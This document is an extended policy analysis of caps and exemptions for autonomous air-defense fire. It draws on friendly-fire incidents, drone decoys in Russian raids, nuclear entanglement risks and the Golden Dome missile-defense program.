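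The clearest case of a machine acting without its crew occurred on March 24, 2003, when a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that destroyed the radar's antenna, but no one was killed. Norsk Luftvern says that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover from incoming fire. A rule requiring only that the weapon be of an operator-supervised type would not have helped, because the operators were in a shelter and not supervising it.

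### The Red Sea, December 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One hit a jet after both crew members had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet. A Navy investigation found the incident entirely avoidable, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

Nearly every identification method failed. Link 16, the network that shares tracks between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had been faulty for weeks, but a new shift had just taken over and didn't know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Gettysburg*'s watch team believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The returning jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, Task & Purpose reports.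 U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people challenging bad decisions, as causes.

Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it. The officer who could have ordered a cease-fire did not do so until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. In that time, an automatic system capped at ten launches a minute could have fired about 50 missiles, and one exempt from the cap could have fired every missile it had.

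### Kuwait, March 2026

CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, states in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down the three F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM did not specify whether the shots came from the ground or from another aircraft.

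Anonymous sources told reporters that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the jet may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. The former pilot in Air & Space Forces Magazine thought the crews' survival suggested that the missiles were heat-seeking, had small warheads and were fired from behind. But *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) calls the report that a single Kuwaiti fighter was responsible uncorroborated. Valduga wrote in September that public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification, and no published result of the investigation has turned up since.

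New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) named a Patriot battery as the suspected shooter and linked the incident to the debate over fully automated weapons. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired instead, the lesson is nearly the opposite, because a trained human, possibly close enough to see the jets, made the same mistake three times. Iranian drones had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so everyone was tense.

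Most recently, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", according to Abraham (2026) in *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft*. Because officials can change the label, a cap's reporting rule should describe the event, such as any shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft.

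### What a human check is worth

Humans made the decision to fire in most of these cases, so requiring a human decision is not enough. More time doesn't reliably help either. The captain of *Vincennes* had nearly five times as long to decide as the Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752, and he also mistook an airliner for a threat. Both men lacked a correct, independent source of information, which the captain of *Sides* could have provided in the first case and the coordination center in Iran in the second.

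But these cases don't show that machines would do better. Humans made nearly all such decisions during these years, so they also made most of the mistakes. Nobody publishes a long investigation when an officer doubts what a screen shows and holds fire, so we have no count of those cases and can't calculate how often the human check works.

The strongest reason to keep the cap in self-defense is that software repeats its errors. Suppose a ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system fails and 20 returning jets all appear as unknown. A crew that wrongly fires at one in ten would attack two of them on average, and might stop after the first radio call alerting it to the mistake. Software that treats every unknown aircraft as hostile would attack all 20. If a whole fleet uses the same software, other ships with the same IFF fault would do the same.

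An automatic mode that is exempt from the cap therefore needs a fast way to stop it. A friendly-fire call over a secure channel could immediately suspend automatic fire at anything slow enough to have a crew, without a commander's order, while fire at ballistic missiles continued. The system would have to authenticate the caller, or an enemy could switch off the defense by radio.

### Closing the airspace

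The surest way to avoid shooting down an airliner is to keep airliners out of the area. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in 2022. Iran had not closed its airspace on the morning it shot down Flight 752, although its forces were expecting cruise missiles.

Closing only part of the airspace can leave airliners exposed. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was flying at 33,000 feet when a missile destroyed it, killing all 298 people aboard. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely. About 160 airliners had crossed the area that day before the authorities did so.

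A closed zone has to extend as far as the weapons in it can reach. A missile that can fly 200 kilometers in any direction threatens about 126,000 square kilometers, an area larger than Bulgaria. Closing that much airspace strands passengers and costs airlines money. The military also has a reason to object, because a closure can reveal that a government expects a raid or is about to start one.

Closing airspace after radars detect a ballistic missile launch is too late to clear it of airliners. A missile takes only about 12 minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, and an airliner at 900 kilometers an hour needs 13 minutes to fly 200 kilometers. Drones at 150 kilometers an hour take 80 minutes to cover that distance, so officials can still clear the sky after a drone raid starts if they act at once.

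A drafter can bar any battery from entering an automatic mode that covers aircraft-like targets until aviation authorities have cleared the airspace within its reach. This would give commanders a reason to request a closure, which they otherwise tend to see as someone else's job. Closing the airspace to airliners would not protect friendly fighters, so they would need fixed return routes where automatic fire is off.

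### Limits on speed and altitude

An exemption can also exclude anything that flies like a crewed aircraft. The figures below are approximate.

| Incoming weapon | Speed and height | Crewed aircraft it resembles | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile near its target | Often over 1,000 m/s, falling steeply | None in normal service | Exempt |
| Sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s, a few meters above the water | A fighter flying very low | Exempt near the ship, except on return routes |
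| Cruise missile over land | 250 m/s, often below 100 m | A fighter, or by speed alone an airliner | Human decision unless the airspace is clear |
| Jet drone | 125 m/s, various heights | An airliner near an airport | Human decision unless the airspace is clear |
| Propeller drone | 40 m/s, usually low | A helicopter or light aircraft | Human decision unless the airspace is clear |

Ballistic missiles are easy to tell from aircraft by their speed, but a Patriot system still mistakenly shot down an F-18. That is a reason to make the system confirm a target's speed over several radar measurements before it fires.

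An altitude limit can easily exclude an airliner at 11 kilometers, but it offers less protection near an airport, where airliners pass through every height that a drone might use. Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752 had just taken off when they were hit, and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 was about to land. Crewed military aircraft can also fly extremely low. The Iranian pilots in Binnie's report claimed to have reached Kuwait flying less than 15 meters above the sea.

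### When a person has to decide

The rule for any target that could carry people has to specify what happens if the officer can't get an answer in time. The operator who shot down Flight 752 fired when his superiors did not answer. A software lock could have prevented this by keeping the launcher from firing at an aircraft-like target until a second person approved.

The lock is risky because an enemy would try to cut the battery's communications before attacking. Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, which never fired back, and 37 sailors died. *Vincennes* shot down the airliner a little over a year later, in the same waters.

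A rough calculation shows when firing is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that the target is an airliner with N people aboard, and d the number of deaths if a real attacker gets through. If the shot always hits, firing saves lives on average only when

p < d ÷ (d + N)

If an airliner would have 176 people on board and a drone or missile aimed at a city would kill one person on average, the crew should hold fire when the chance that the target is an airliner exceeds 1 in 177. For a ship with an expected loss of 37 sailors, the threshold is about 17 percent. This calculation ignores the ship's military value and the chance that a hit starts a war, but it suggests that a battery defending a city should usually hold fire when in doubt, while the case for shooting is stronger for a warship at sea.

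Closing the airspace changes the answer because it makes p very small. A battery that has lost contact with headquarters could then be allowed to fire at aircraft-like targets inside a zone that authorities had confirmed was empty. Elsewhere, the lock would stay on, but the battery could still fire automatically at ballistic missiles.

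## Accounting for decoys and feints

Those airliners and friendly jets resembled threats by accident, but an enemy can also imitate a threat on purpose. A decoy is an object that imitates a weapon or an aircraft, and a feint is an approach that only looks like an attack. An attacker may use either to make the defender use up interceptors, to make the defender's batteries reveal themselves by switching on radars or firing, or to provoke a shot that makes the defender look like the aggressor. Attackers have often achieved the first two aims, but clear cases of provocation are much harder to find.

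A cap gives decoys something else to use up, because each shot at one spends part of the allowance as well as an interceptor.

### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

When Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, Syria had 19 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles in and around the Bekaa Valley. Israel first sent in small remotely piloted aircraft. Syrian crews turned on their radars to track them, and Israeli F-4 jets then fired missiles that home in on radar signals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which relies heavily on the recollections of Israel's air commander, David Ivry, Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours without losing a plane. (Some accounts give a higher number of batteries.)

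The decoys didn't achieve this by themselves. Israeli crews had practiced against dummy sites for months, and Ivry says he knew the location of every battery that morning. Israel had also sent decoy drones against Syrian batteries in 1973. The Syrians fired at them, but the attacking aircraft didn't follow closely enough, and the operation failed.

Before the 1982 strike, Syria ordered its own fighters to land. Ivry thinks its commanders wanted a "free-fire zone" where their missile crews could shoot at anything that flew. Clearing the sky of friendly aircraft is a sensible precaution, but it also removes one of the main reasons to hesitate before firing at an unknown object.

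A cap would not have helped the Syrians, because switching on a radar isn't an engagement. An automatic mode that responds to every track could make the problem worse, because an attacker can predict the response. A defensive exemption should therefore permit fire without requiring it, so that a commander can keep some batteries silent during a raid.

### Decoys in Russian raids

Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its raids on Ukraine since 2024. Many are Gerberas, cheap drones that resemble the armed Geran-2s they fly with, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025). The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Anokhin (2026) says in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* that the decoys mainly distract, exhaust and film air defenses, although some carry small munitions.

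Since September 8, 2025, Ukrainian officials have published the approximate number of strike drones in Russian raids alongside the total, so analysts can estimate the number of decoys by subtraction. In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones, leaving 40 percent as decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put the share at 38 percent for the same month, but it also used Ukrainian Air Force reports, so its figure isn't independent confirmation. For January through August 2025, Anokhin appears to have counted a fixed 59 percent of each month's drones as strike drones, so those figures can't show whether the decoy share was rising.

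The share of decoys also varies from raid to raid. Anokhin finds that it is usually higher in mass raids and can fall to 20 percent in small, targeted ones. It also differs between large raids. On December 5–6, about 54 percent of 653 drones were decoys, compared with 37 percent of 635 on December 22–23.

Estimates for 2026 are similar or slightly lower. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counted 35 percent decoys among April's 6,583 drones. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gives 30 to 40 percent for May, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives 35 to 40 percent for large raids.

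There seems to be no comparable estimate for this autumn, but the growing number of jet drones sets an upper limit on the share of decoys. If no decoys have jet engines, there can't be more decoys than propeller drones. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) puts the jet share of Russia's drones at about 44 percent for November, so at most about 56 percent were decoys. The limit is much lower for some recent small raids. On the night Vivdych described, 52 of 77 drones were jets, so at most 32 percent were decoys. A few nights later, 105 of 123 drones were jets, which lowered the limit to 15 percent. For a large raid, 35 to 40 percent is still a reasonable planning figure, but a drafter shouldn't write it into a rule.

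Decoys also make a defense look better than it is. In December 2025, about 17 percent of all the drones hit something. If every hit came from a strike drone, 29 percent of the strike drones hit something.

Anokhin argues that in raids of more than 400 drones, which usually include missiles, the drones matter more for exhausting the defenses than for what they hit. The low hit rates, such as about 5 percent on December 26–27, fit this argument. But large raids also tend to go deeper into Ukraine, which gives defenders more time to shoot, so the low rates don't prove that Russia intended the drones mainly to exhaust the defenses.

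### What decoys cost under a cap

In the earlier example of 40 ballistic missiles in two minutes, the cap left the defense 52 launches, 20 of them autonomous. Suppose slow drones arrive in those two minutes and the computer fires at them too.

| Autonomous launches spent on drones | Launches left for missiles | Expected leakers, shots spread | Expected leakers, fired in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 2.9 | 14.3 |
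| 10 | 42 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| 20 | 32 | 11.2 | 24.2 |

The drones do little harm at first to a crew that spreads its shots, because they only take away second shots. Once the crew has lost 12 launches, each further loss leaves a missile with no interceptor, which does ten times as much harm as losing a second shot. If a crew fires in pairs, the drones do serious harm from the start.

The crew can often wait. An ordinary drone covers only 5 kilometers in two minutes, so the battery can ignore drones well beyond that distance until the missile raid is over. Waiting is riskier with faster jet drones, and it fails if the attacker times the drones to arrive with the missiles.

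An unlimited exemption removes the competition for launches but lets decoys use up interceptors. Suppose the battery has 80 interceptors, enough to fire two at each of 40 missiles, and 60 drones arrive during the hour before the missile raid. If the computer fires one interceptor at each drone, it has 20 left for the missiles, and about 22 missiles get through. A cap of ten launches a minute wouldn't have prevented this, because the drones came at only one a minute.

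### Separate allowances by type of threat

A drafter can protect the magazine by reserving some interceptors for ballistic missiles. With a reserve of 40, the battery in the example could fire at only 40 of the 60 drones. It would then have one interceptor for each missile, and about four missiles would get through instead of 22.

Holding this reserve means the battery can't fire at the other 20 drones. If 60 percent of them are armed, guns or other defenses must stop 12 armed drones. If the missiles never come, the reserve will have done harm without any benefit, so a commander needs the power to release it.

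Splitting the 20 autonomous launches allowed per minute evenly between missiles and drones would raise the expected number of missiles that get through to 3.8, even on a night without drones. It would be better to let the crew use the drone allowance against missiles, but not the missile allowance against drones.

The categories are also getting harder to separate. By August 2026, jets made up as many as two-thirds of the attack drones in some Russian strikes, according to the Ukrainian Air Force spokesman quoted in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026). A rule that lists "drones" and "missiles" would put a jet drone in the same category as a drone a third as fast. Time to impact is a better criterion, and a computer can estimate it from the threat's track. However, a decoy that flies fast enough would still draw on the allowance for urgent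 threats.

### Cheap interceptors for cheap targets

Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones. They destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types in May 2026, according to *З червня 2026 року Україна збиває дедалі менше російських дронів* (Колеснікова, 2026). Defenders who can stop a decoy with a cheap drone don't need to identify it as one.

A cap on launches could discourage crews from using cheap interceptors against possible decoys. If an interceptor drone and a Patriot each count as one launch, a crew close to its limit has a reason to choose the weapon more likely to hit, which will often be the Patriot. A drafter should therefore give cheap, short-range interceptors a separate, much larger allowance, or exempt them from the cap when they are used against uncrewed targets near the protected site.

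If a crew sends a cheap interceptor that can't catch its target, there may not be time to fire an expensive one. Jet drones now fly too fast for some interceptor drones to stop reliably, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026), although Anokhin cites reports that one Ukrainian model, the Sting, has brought some down.

### Letting drones pass, and telling them apart

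A defense saves the most interceptors by not firing at decoys. But an enemy can put a warhead in a decoy that defenders have learned to ignore, as Russia has done. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has described a new version of the Gerbera decoy drone with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometers (Rushton, 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*). Russian forces have also used Gerberas with cameras and radio control to chase moving targets near the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

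Better classification helps only as long as the enemy doesn't adapt. Suppose 100 drones arrive, 40 of them decoys, and the software labels 95 percent of each kind correctly. A crew that ignores everything labeled a decoy avoids firing at 38 decoys but lets three armed drones pass. If the enemy then puts warheads in ten of the decoys without changing how they look, the same crew lets 12 or 13 armed drones pass. The crew could not predict this from the software's accuracy on last month's raids.

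Attackers can also make an armed drone look more dangerous than it is. Russia has fitted mock air-to-air missiles to some Shaheds, according to a Ukrainian defense adviser quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. He says the aim is to intimidate Ukrainian aviation and draw the attention of interceptor units. Some Shaheds have carried real missiles, so a crew can't safely assume a missile is fake.

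Ignoring a drone that might be armed can still be the right choice when interceptors are scarce. In the 40-missile example, a second shot at a missile prevents 0.09 leakers on average. The same interceptor, if it is equally likely to hit a drone, stops 0.9 armed drones multiplied by the chance that the drone is armed. The crew should therefore save the shot for the missile if

chance that the drone is armed < 0.1 × (damage from a missile ÷ damage from an armed drone)

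If a missile does five times as much damage as an armed drone, the crew should let the drone pass when the chance that it is armed is below 50 percent. This assumes that the missiles are coming. If they are not, even a small chance that the drone is armed may justify an inexpensive shot.

Software that recognizes decoys is safer for deciding what to shoot first than for deciding what never to shoot. A defender can still let a ballistic missile fall on an empty field, as Israel often did in June 2025, without knowing whether it has a warhead. This works less well for drones, which can turn toward a city after the software has classified them as harmless.

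### Has anyone used a decoy to provoke a war?

No public case seems to show a government sending a decoy to draw fire and then using that shot as a reason to escalate, though some come close.

In July 1970, Israeli fighters posed as a routine reconnaissance flight over Egypt and lured Soviet pilots into an ambush, shooting down five of their planes. The feint targeted a nuclear superpower, but Israel wanted the air battle itself rather than an excuse for a larger one. The two governments tacitly agreed to let the matter drop.

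A single drone set off a serious clash in February 2018. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed a Syrian air base. Syrian defenses shot down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked more sites, about a dozen in total. But Israel described the drone as a surveillance drone, and there is no good evidence that Iran sent it to provoke a response. Even a narrow exemption would have covered shooting down the drone, but the fighting escalated after Israel bombed the base.

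Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 is the most obvious recent case of a suspected provocation, but nobody has publicly established whether Russia sent the drones there on purpose. If Russia wanted a pretext, it didn't use the one the incident gave it.

A decoy is probably a poor tool for provocation if the defender only intercepts, because it carries no crew, and a government that kept the radar track can show where the decoy was heading. A provocateur would do better with a crewed aircraft, or with a drone near a border, where an interceptor that misses might land in another country. The limits on firing at aircraft and across borders already address both cases.

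The hypothesis is much more worrying if the exemption also covers strikes on launchers. The defender's software could mistake a decoy for the start of an attack, strike the launch site and kill its crew. The provocateur could then point to its dead soldiers, while the defender's only evidence of an attack would be an unarmed drone.

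## Handling nuclear-linked sites and strategic missiles

Striking the supposed source of an attack is most dangerous near nuclear forces. A government that thinks someone is destroying its nuclear weapons, or the radars that warn of a nuclear strike, may use those weapons before it loses them. Interception is much less risky, but an interceptor is also a rocket, and another country's radar may detect it.

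### How nuclear and conventional forces mix

Nuclear entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or bases, so that action against one affects the other. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has written much of the research on it. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, give examples from China, Russia and the United States:

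- Some American and Russian ports host submarines that carry nuclear weapons alongside submarines that don't.
- American early-warning satellites and radars can detect a nuclear strike and can also alert defenses against conventional missiles.
- China's DF-26 missile reportedly accepts either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

Acton considers the entanglement of nuclear and non-nuclear systems largely new. "During the Cold War, the nuclear and non-nuclear domains were largely distinct," he says in Brown's *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. But according to a paper published by NSI (2021), nuclear and conventional systems already shared locations in the Cold War. If so, the world has lived with some entanglement for decades without a nuclear war, which is mildly reassuring.

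Horowitz and colleagues call escalation accidental when a state does something it never intended, for example because a machine malfunctions. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without knowing that it is crossing a rival's red line. Requiring human approval can prevent a computer from bombing a radar by mistake, but it does little to prevent inadvertent escalation unless the approving officer knows whether the radar also serves the rival's nuclear forces.

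### Defending a site that nuclear forces depend on

Suppose one country fires conventional missiles at another's early-warning radar because the radar also supports ordinary air defenses. Once the radar stops working, the defending country's leaders can no longer see whether nuclear missiles are following, and they may conclude that the attacker wanted to blind them. To protect their mobile nuclear missiles, they send them out of their bases. The attacker sees the missiles moving and suspects preparations for a nuclear strike.

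The owner of the site might therefore escalate first, believing it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. The attacker might then misread the owner's precautions and escalate too. Such precautions are hard to interpret because, as Perkovich (2026) notes, governments raise the alert level of rocket forces to prepare a launch, to send a signal or to protect their weapons. Soviet leaders did this in the Far East during border clashes with China in 1969.

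Successful interception stops this chain at the first step, so a cap tight enough to let missiles through is especially risky here.

Ukraine has attacked nuclear-linked sites in Russia. In May 2024, its drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia and attacked another near Orsk, far to the east. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Russia's nuclear doctrine lists attacks that disrupt its nuclear forces among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia responded with conventional raids.

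These cases are evidence against the more alarming versions of the theory, but they don't settle what would happen between two nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. They might interpret an American attack on the same radars very differently.

Ukraine also had an obvious conventional reason to hit the bombers, which had been firing cruise missiles at its cities. The United States has likewise used B-52s, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, for conventional strikes on missile and command sites in Iran, as Barrett (2026) reports in *The US Air Force just used its oldest bomber to attack Iran*. A country that uses its nuclear bombers in conventional wars gives its enemies a reason to attack those bombers.

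The June 2025 attack also gave very little warning. If a quarter of the drones had taken off together 5 kilometers from one base and flown at 100 kilometers an hour, 29 would have arrived three minutes later. An officer who needed ten seconds per approval could have approved only 18 shots in that time. The buffers that protect a base near a border would not have helped, because the attack began deep inside Russia.

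Automatic retaliation would have been useless or dangerous. Software that traced the drones to their launch points would have fired at trucks on Russian roads, while software programmed to attribute any attack on a bomber base to a hostile nuclear power could have struck the wrong country.

American bases may face the same threat. News reports in March 2026 described drone incursions over a strategic US air base. By September, the Air Force was looking for AI-controlled drone swarms to guard its bases (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*). Unlike a gun, a swarm can leave the base it protects, so its exemption should end at a fixed, software-enforced boundary around the base.

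### Intercepting a missile that may be nuclear

A defender usually can't tell what warhead a long-range missile carries. A nuclear-armed defender that believes the warhead is nuclear might retaliate before the missile lands. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, says that only the United States and Russia could respond that fast. China was considering a similar posture in 2019, so it may now be able to as well.

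Acton called this danger after launch "only a theoretical possibility", with the probable exception of Hiroshima, where the Japanese presumably took the American bomber for a conventional one. The war in Ukraine has since added evidence. In November 2024, Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile carried no nuclear warheads, and Moscow said it had warned Washington about 30 minutes before the launch. Russia has also fired many Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, at Ukraine. None of these launches led to a nuclear response, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

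The 2026 war with Iran is a poor test too. Most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, and its reactor near Dimona is within range of Iran's missiles. But Iran has no nuclear warheads, so Israel could assume that every incoming missile was conventional.

The chance that an incoming missile is nuclear is a reason to fire more interceptors at it, not to withhold fire. Suppose an ordinary missile that gets through kills one person on average, while a nuclear one would kill 100,000. A missile with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being nuclear would then kill about 100 people on average if it got through. If each interceptor hits 90 percent of the time, firing a third one cuts the chance that the missile gets through from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which saves 0.9 lives on average. The first shot at an ordinary missile saves the same number. A cap on launches would discourage the third shot, so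 a cap on engagements is better here.

Shooting down the missile is also fairly safe. If it is conventional, the defender has only used up some interceptors. If it is nuclear, the collision is very unlikely to set off the warhead, though it may scatter plutonium.

The uncertainty is much more dangerous before launch, when the defender might attack the launcher. In 1962, the Soviet Union shipped about 80 coastal defense cruise missiles to Cuba with nuclear warheads. American intelligence spotted the missiles, wrongly concluded they were conventional, and gave that estimate to the officers planning an invasion. Software that chose targets from the same intelligence would also have treated the missiles as conventional.

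Even good software would probably sometimes mistake a nuclear launcher for a conventional one. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, ten of them nuclear, and the software identifies each kind correctly 95 percent of the time. If it destroys every launcher it labels conventional, the chance that it hits at least one nuclear launcher is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The chance would be higher if the two kinds were parked side by side. Acton writes that China seems to organize its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, but that their deployment areas may overlap.

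Acton recommends that officials receive a formal assessment of the escalation risk before they authorize strikes on weapons like these. An autonomous strike would skip that assessment unless officials had already completed it for every launcher the attacking weapon might find.

### When an interceptor looks like an attack

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Even one missile was alarming because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could have blinded its radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase that Russian leaders would use to order a nuclear strike. Within minutes, the operators could see that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia.

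Norway had sent notice weeks earlier, but it never reached the radar crew. Experts disagree about how close Russia came to launching anything. At a minimum, the case shows that one harmless rocket can trigger a nuclear alert, even in a year when relations between Russia and the West were good.

An interceptor could cause a similar alarm. If the United States fired from Alaska at North Korean missiles, some of its interceptors could fly toward Russia. If it fired two interceptors at each of ten missiles, Russian operators would see 20 rockets rising within minutes. They might believe the United States was using North Korea's attack as cover for its own.

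However, Russia's own satellites would probably have detected the North Korean launches, which would explain the interceptors. There seems to be no public case of a nuclear power mistaking an interceptor for a nuclear strike. In the nearest recent example, in July 2026, NATO operators mistook a stray Russian air defense missile for a ballistic missile, which led to air raid sirens but no retaliation. The fear that interceptors could be misread is therefore reasonable, but it rests mostly on analogy with 1995.

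Automated defenses increase the number of rockets that appear at once, since a computer can fire at ten missiles almost simultaneously. Automation on the other side could be worse, because people sometimes trust a computer's conclusion over their own judgment. Horowitz and colleagues warn that this habit, called automation bias, could affect nuclear early warning. A crew that trusts a computer's label of "attack" might not take the extra minutes that resolved the 1995 false alarm.

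### Do missile defenses make nuclear war less likely?

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each side two defended areas, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors in each. Its supporters reasoned that peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a defense against retaliation would endanger peace.

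Even a small missile defense can frighten a rival, because a defense that could stop few warheads in a full attack might stop most of those left after the defender strikes first. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the defender has 40 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of hitting. If the rival launches all 200 warheads, the interceptors stop 28 on average and 172 get through. But if the defender strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the warheads, the rival has only 20 left. The defender can then fire two interceptors at each, and on average fewer than two warheads get through.

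Acton and colleagues write that China and Russia both fear that the United States could destroy much of their nuclear forces, possibly with conventional weapons, and then intercept whatever remained. It's debatable whether the United States could do this, but governments plan for the possibility. The fear could also affect how the two countries use automation, since Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country is more likely to accept risky automation in its nuclear forces if it doubts that those forces would survive an attack.

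The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018, President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons that can evade missile defenses and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. He had other reasons to want new weapons, but his explanation is at least some evidence that missile defenses encourage rivals to build weapons that can evade them.

Supporters of missile defense answer that it gives leaders more time to decide. A president who has no defenses and sees three missiles coming may feel pressure to retaliate before knowing who fired them or why. If interceptors are likely to stop all three, the president can wait. Interception seemed to reduce the pressure to retaliate after some of Iran's conventional attacks, though nobody has tested this with nuclear missiles.

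Both arguments seem right, but they apply best to different defenses. Interceptors around a bomber base or an early-warning radar make a first strike less attractive for everyone, because they help their owner retaliate without stopping a rival from retaliating against cities. Interceptors that cover a whole country can weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, so they carry more of the risk that worried the treaty's supporters. An exemption for defending nuclear-linked sites is one of the easiest to justify on grounds of stability.

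### Golden Dome

President Trump's Golden Dome program aims for a nationwide defense. His January 2025 order called for protection against missile attacks from both major and smaller powers, but the official plan has become more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that its priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders.

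Guetlein said the Pentagon plans to connect existing defenses by 2028 and wants to add newer technology by 2035. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $1.2 trillion covers 20 years and a different system, one that would carry out the whole order.

The most contested part of Golden Dome is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. The fleet doesn't exist yet (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors passed ground tests this summer, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

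Money may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. By August, the program had committed 90 percent of its funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). The program's head warned that it would likely end without more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026). Trump asked for another $18 billion through a bill that would need only Republican votes, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that the bill was unlikely to pass. Republicans then lost control of Congress in the November midterms.

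Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the plan on both grounds in their title. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that the orbital part would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, plus constant replacements as satellites fall out of orbit. They think Russia and China could easily get around it, but that it would still provoke destabilizing responses. Both can be true because a rival has to plan for the chance that the system works better than its critics expect.

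China and Russia called the program "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. Relations among the three leaders have since warmed, at least in public. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

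Orbital interceptors would be a difficult case for a defensive exemption. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes. Near the end of the burn, each additional meter per second of speed moves the impact point by about 6 kilometers, so a missile gaining 50 meters per second every second moves its predicted impact point by about 300 kilometers each second. The interceptors' computer can't confirm that the missile will land in a protected area until the engines stop, and by then the satellites can no longer intercept it.

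Requiring human approval would rule out some of these shots. Suppose sensors need 60 seconds to detect and track the missile, and the interceptor needs another 120 seconds to reach it. An officer would have a minute to decide if the missile's engines burn for four minutes, but no time if they burn for three.

A government could instead exempt shots at anything launched from a particular country, such as North Korea. But that would include satellite launches, and hitting a missile during its climb can leave a live warhead to fall on another country along the route. Since the orbital system is still years away, a drafter can reasonably require a human decision for now.

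### Where the exemption should be wider and narrower

Interception should be exempt at least as broadly here as elsewhere, because a missile that gets through can do more damage and cause more panic. The limit on autonomous attacks against nuclear-linked targets should be zero, since a cap of ten outward engagements an hour would still let a computer bomb ten early-warning radars.

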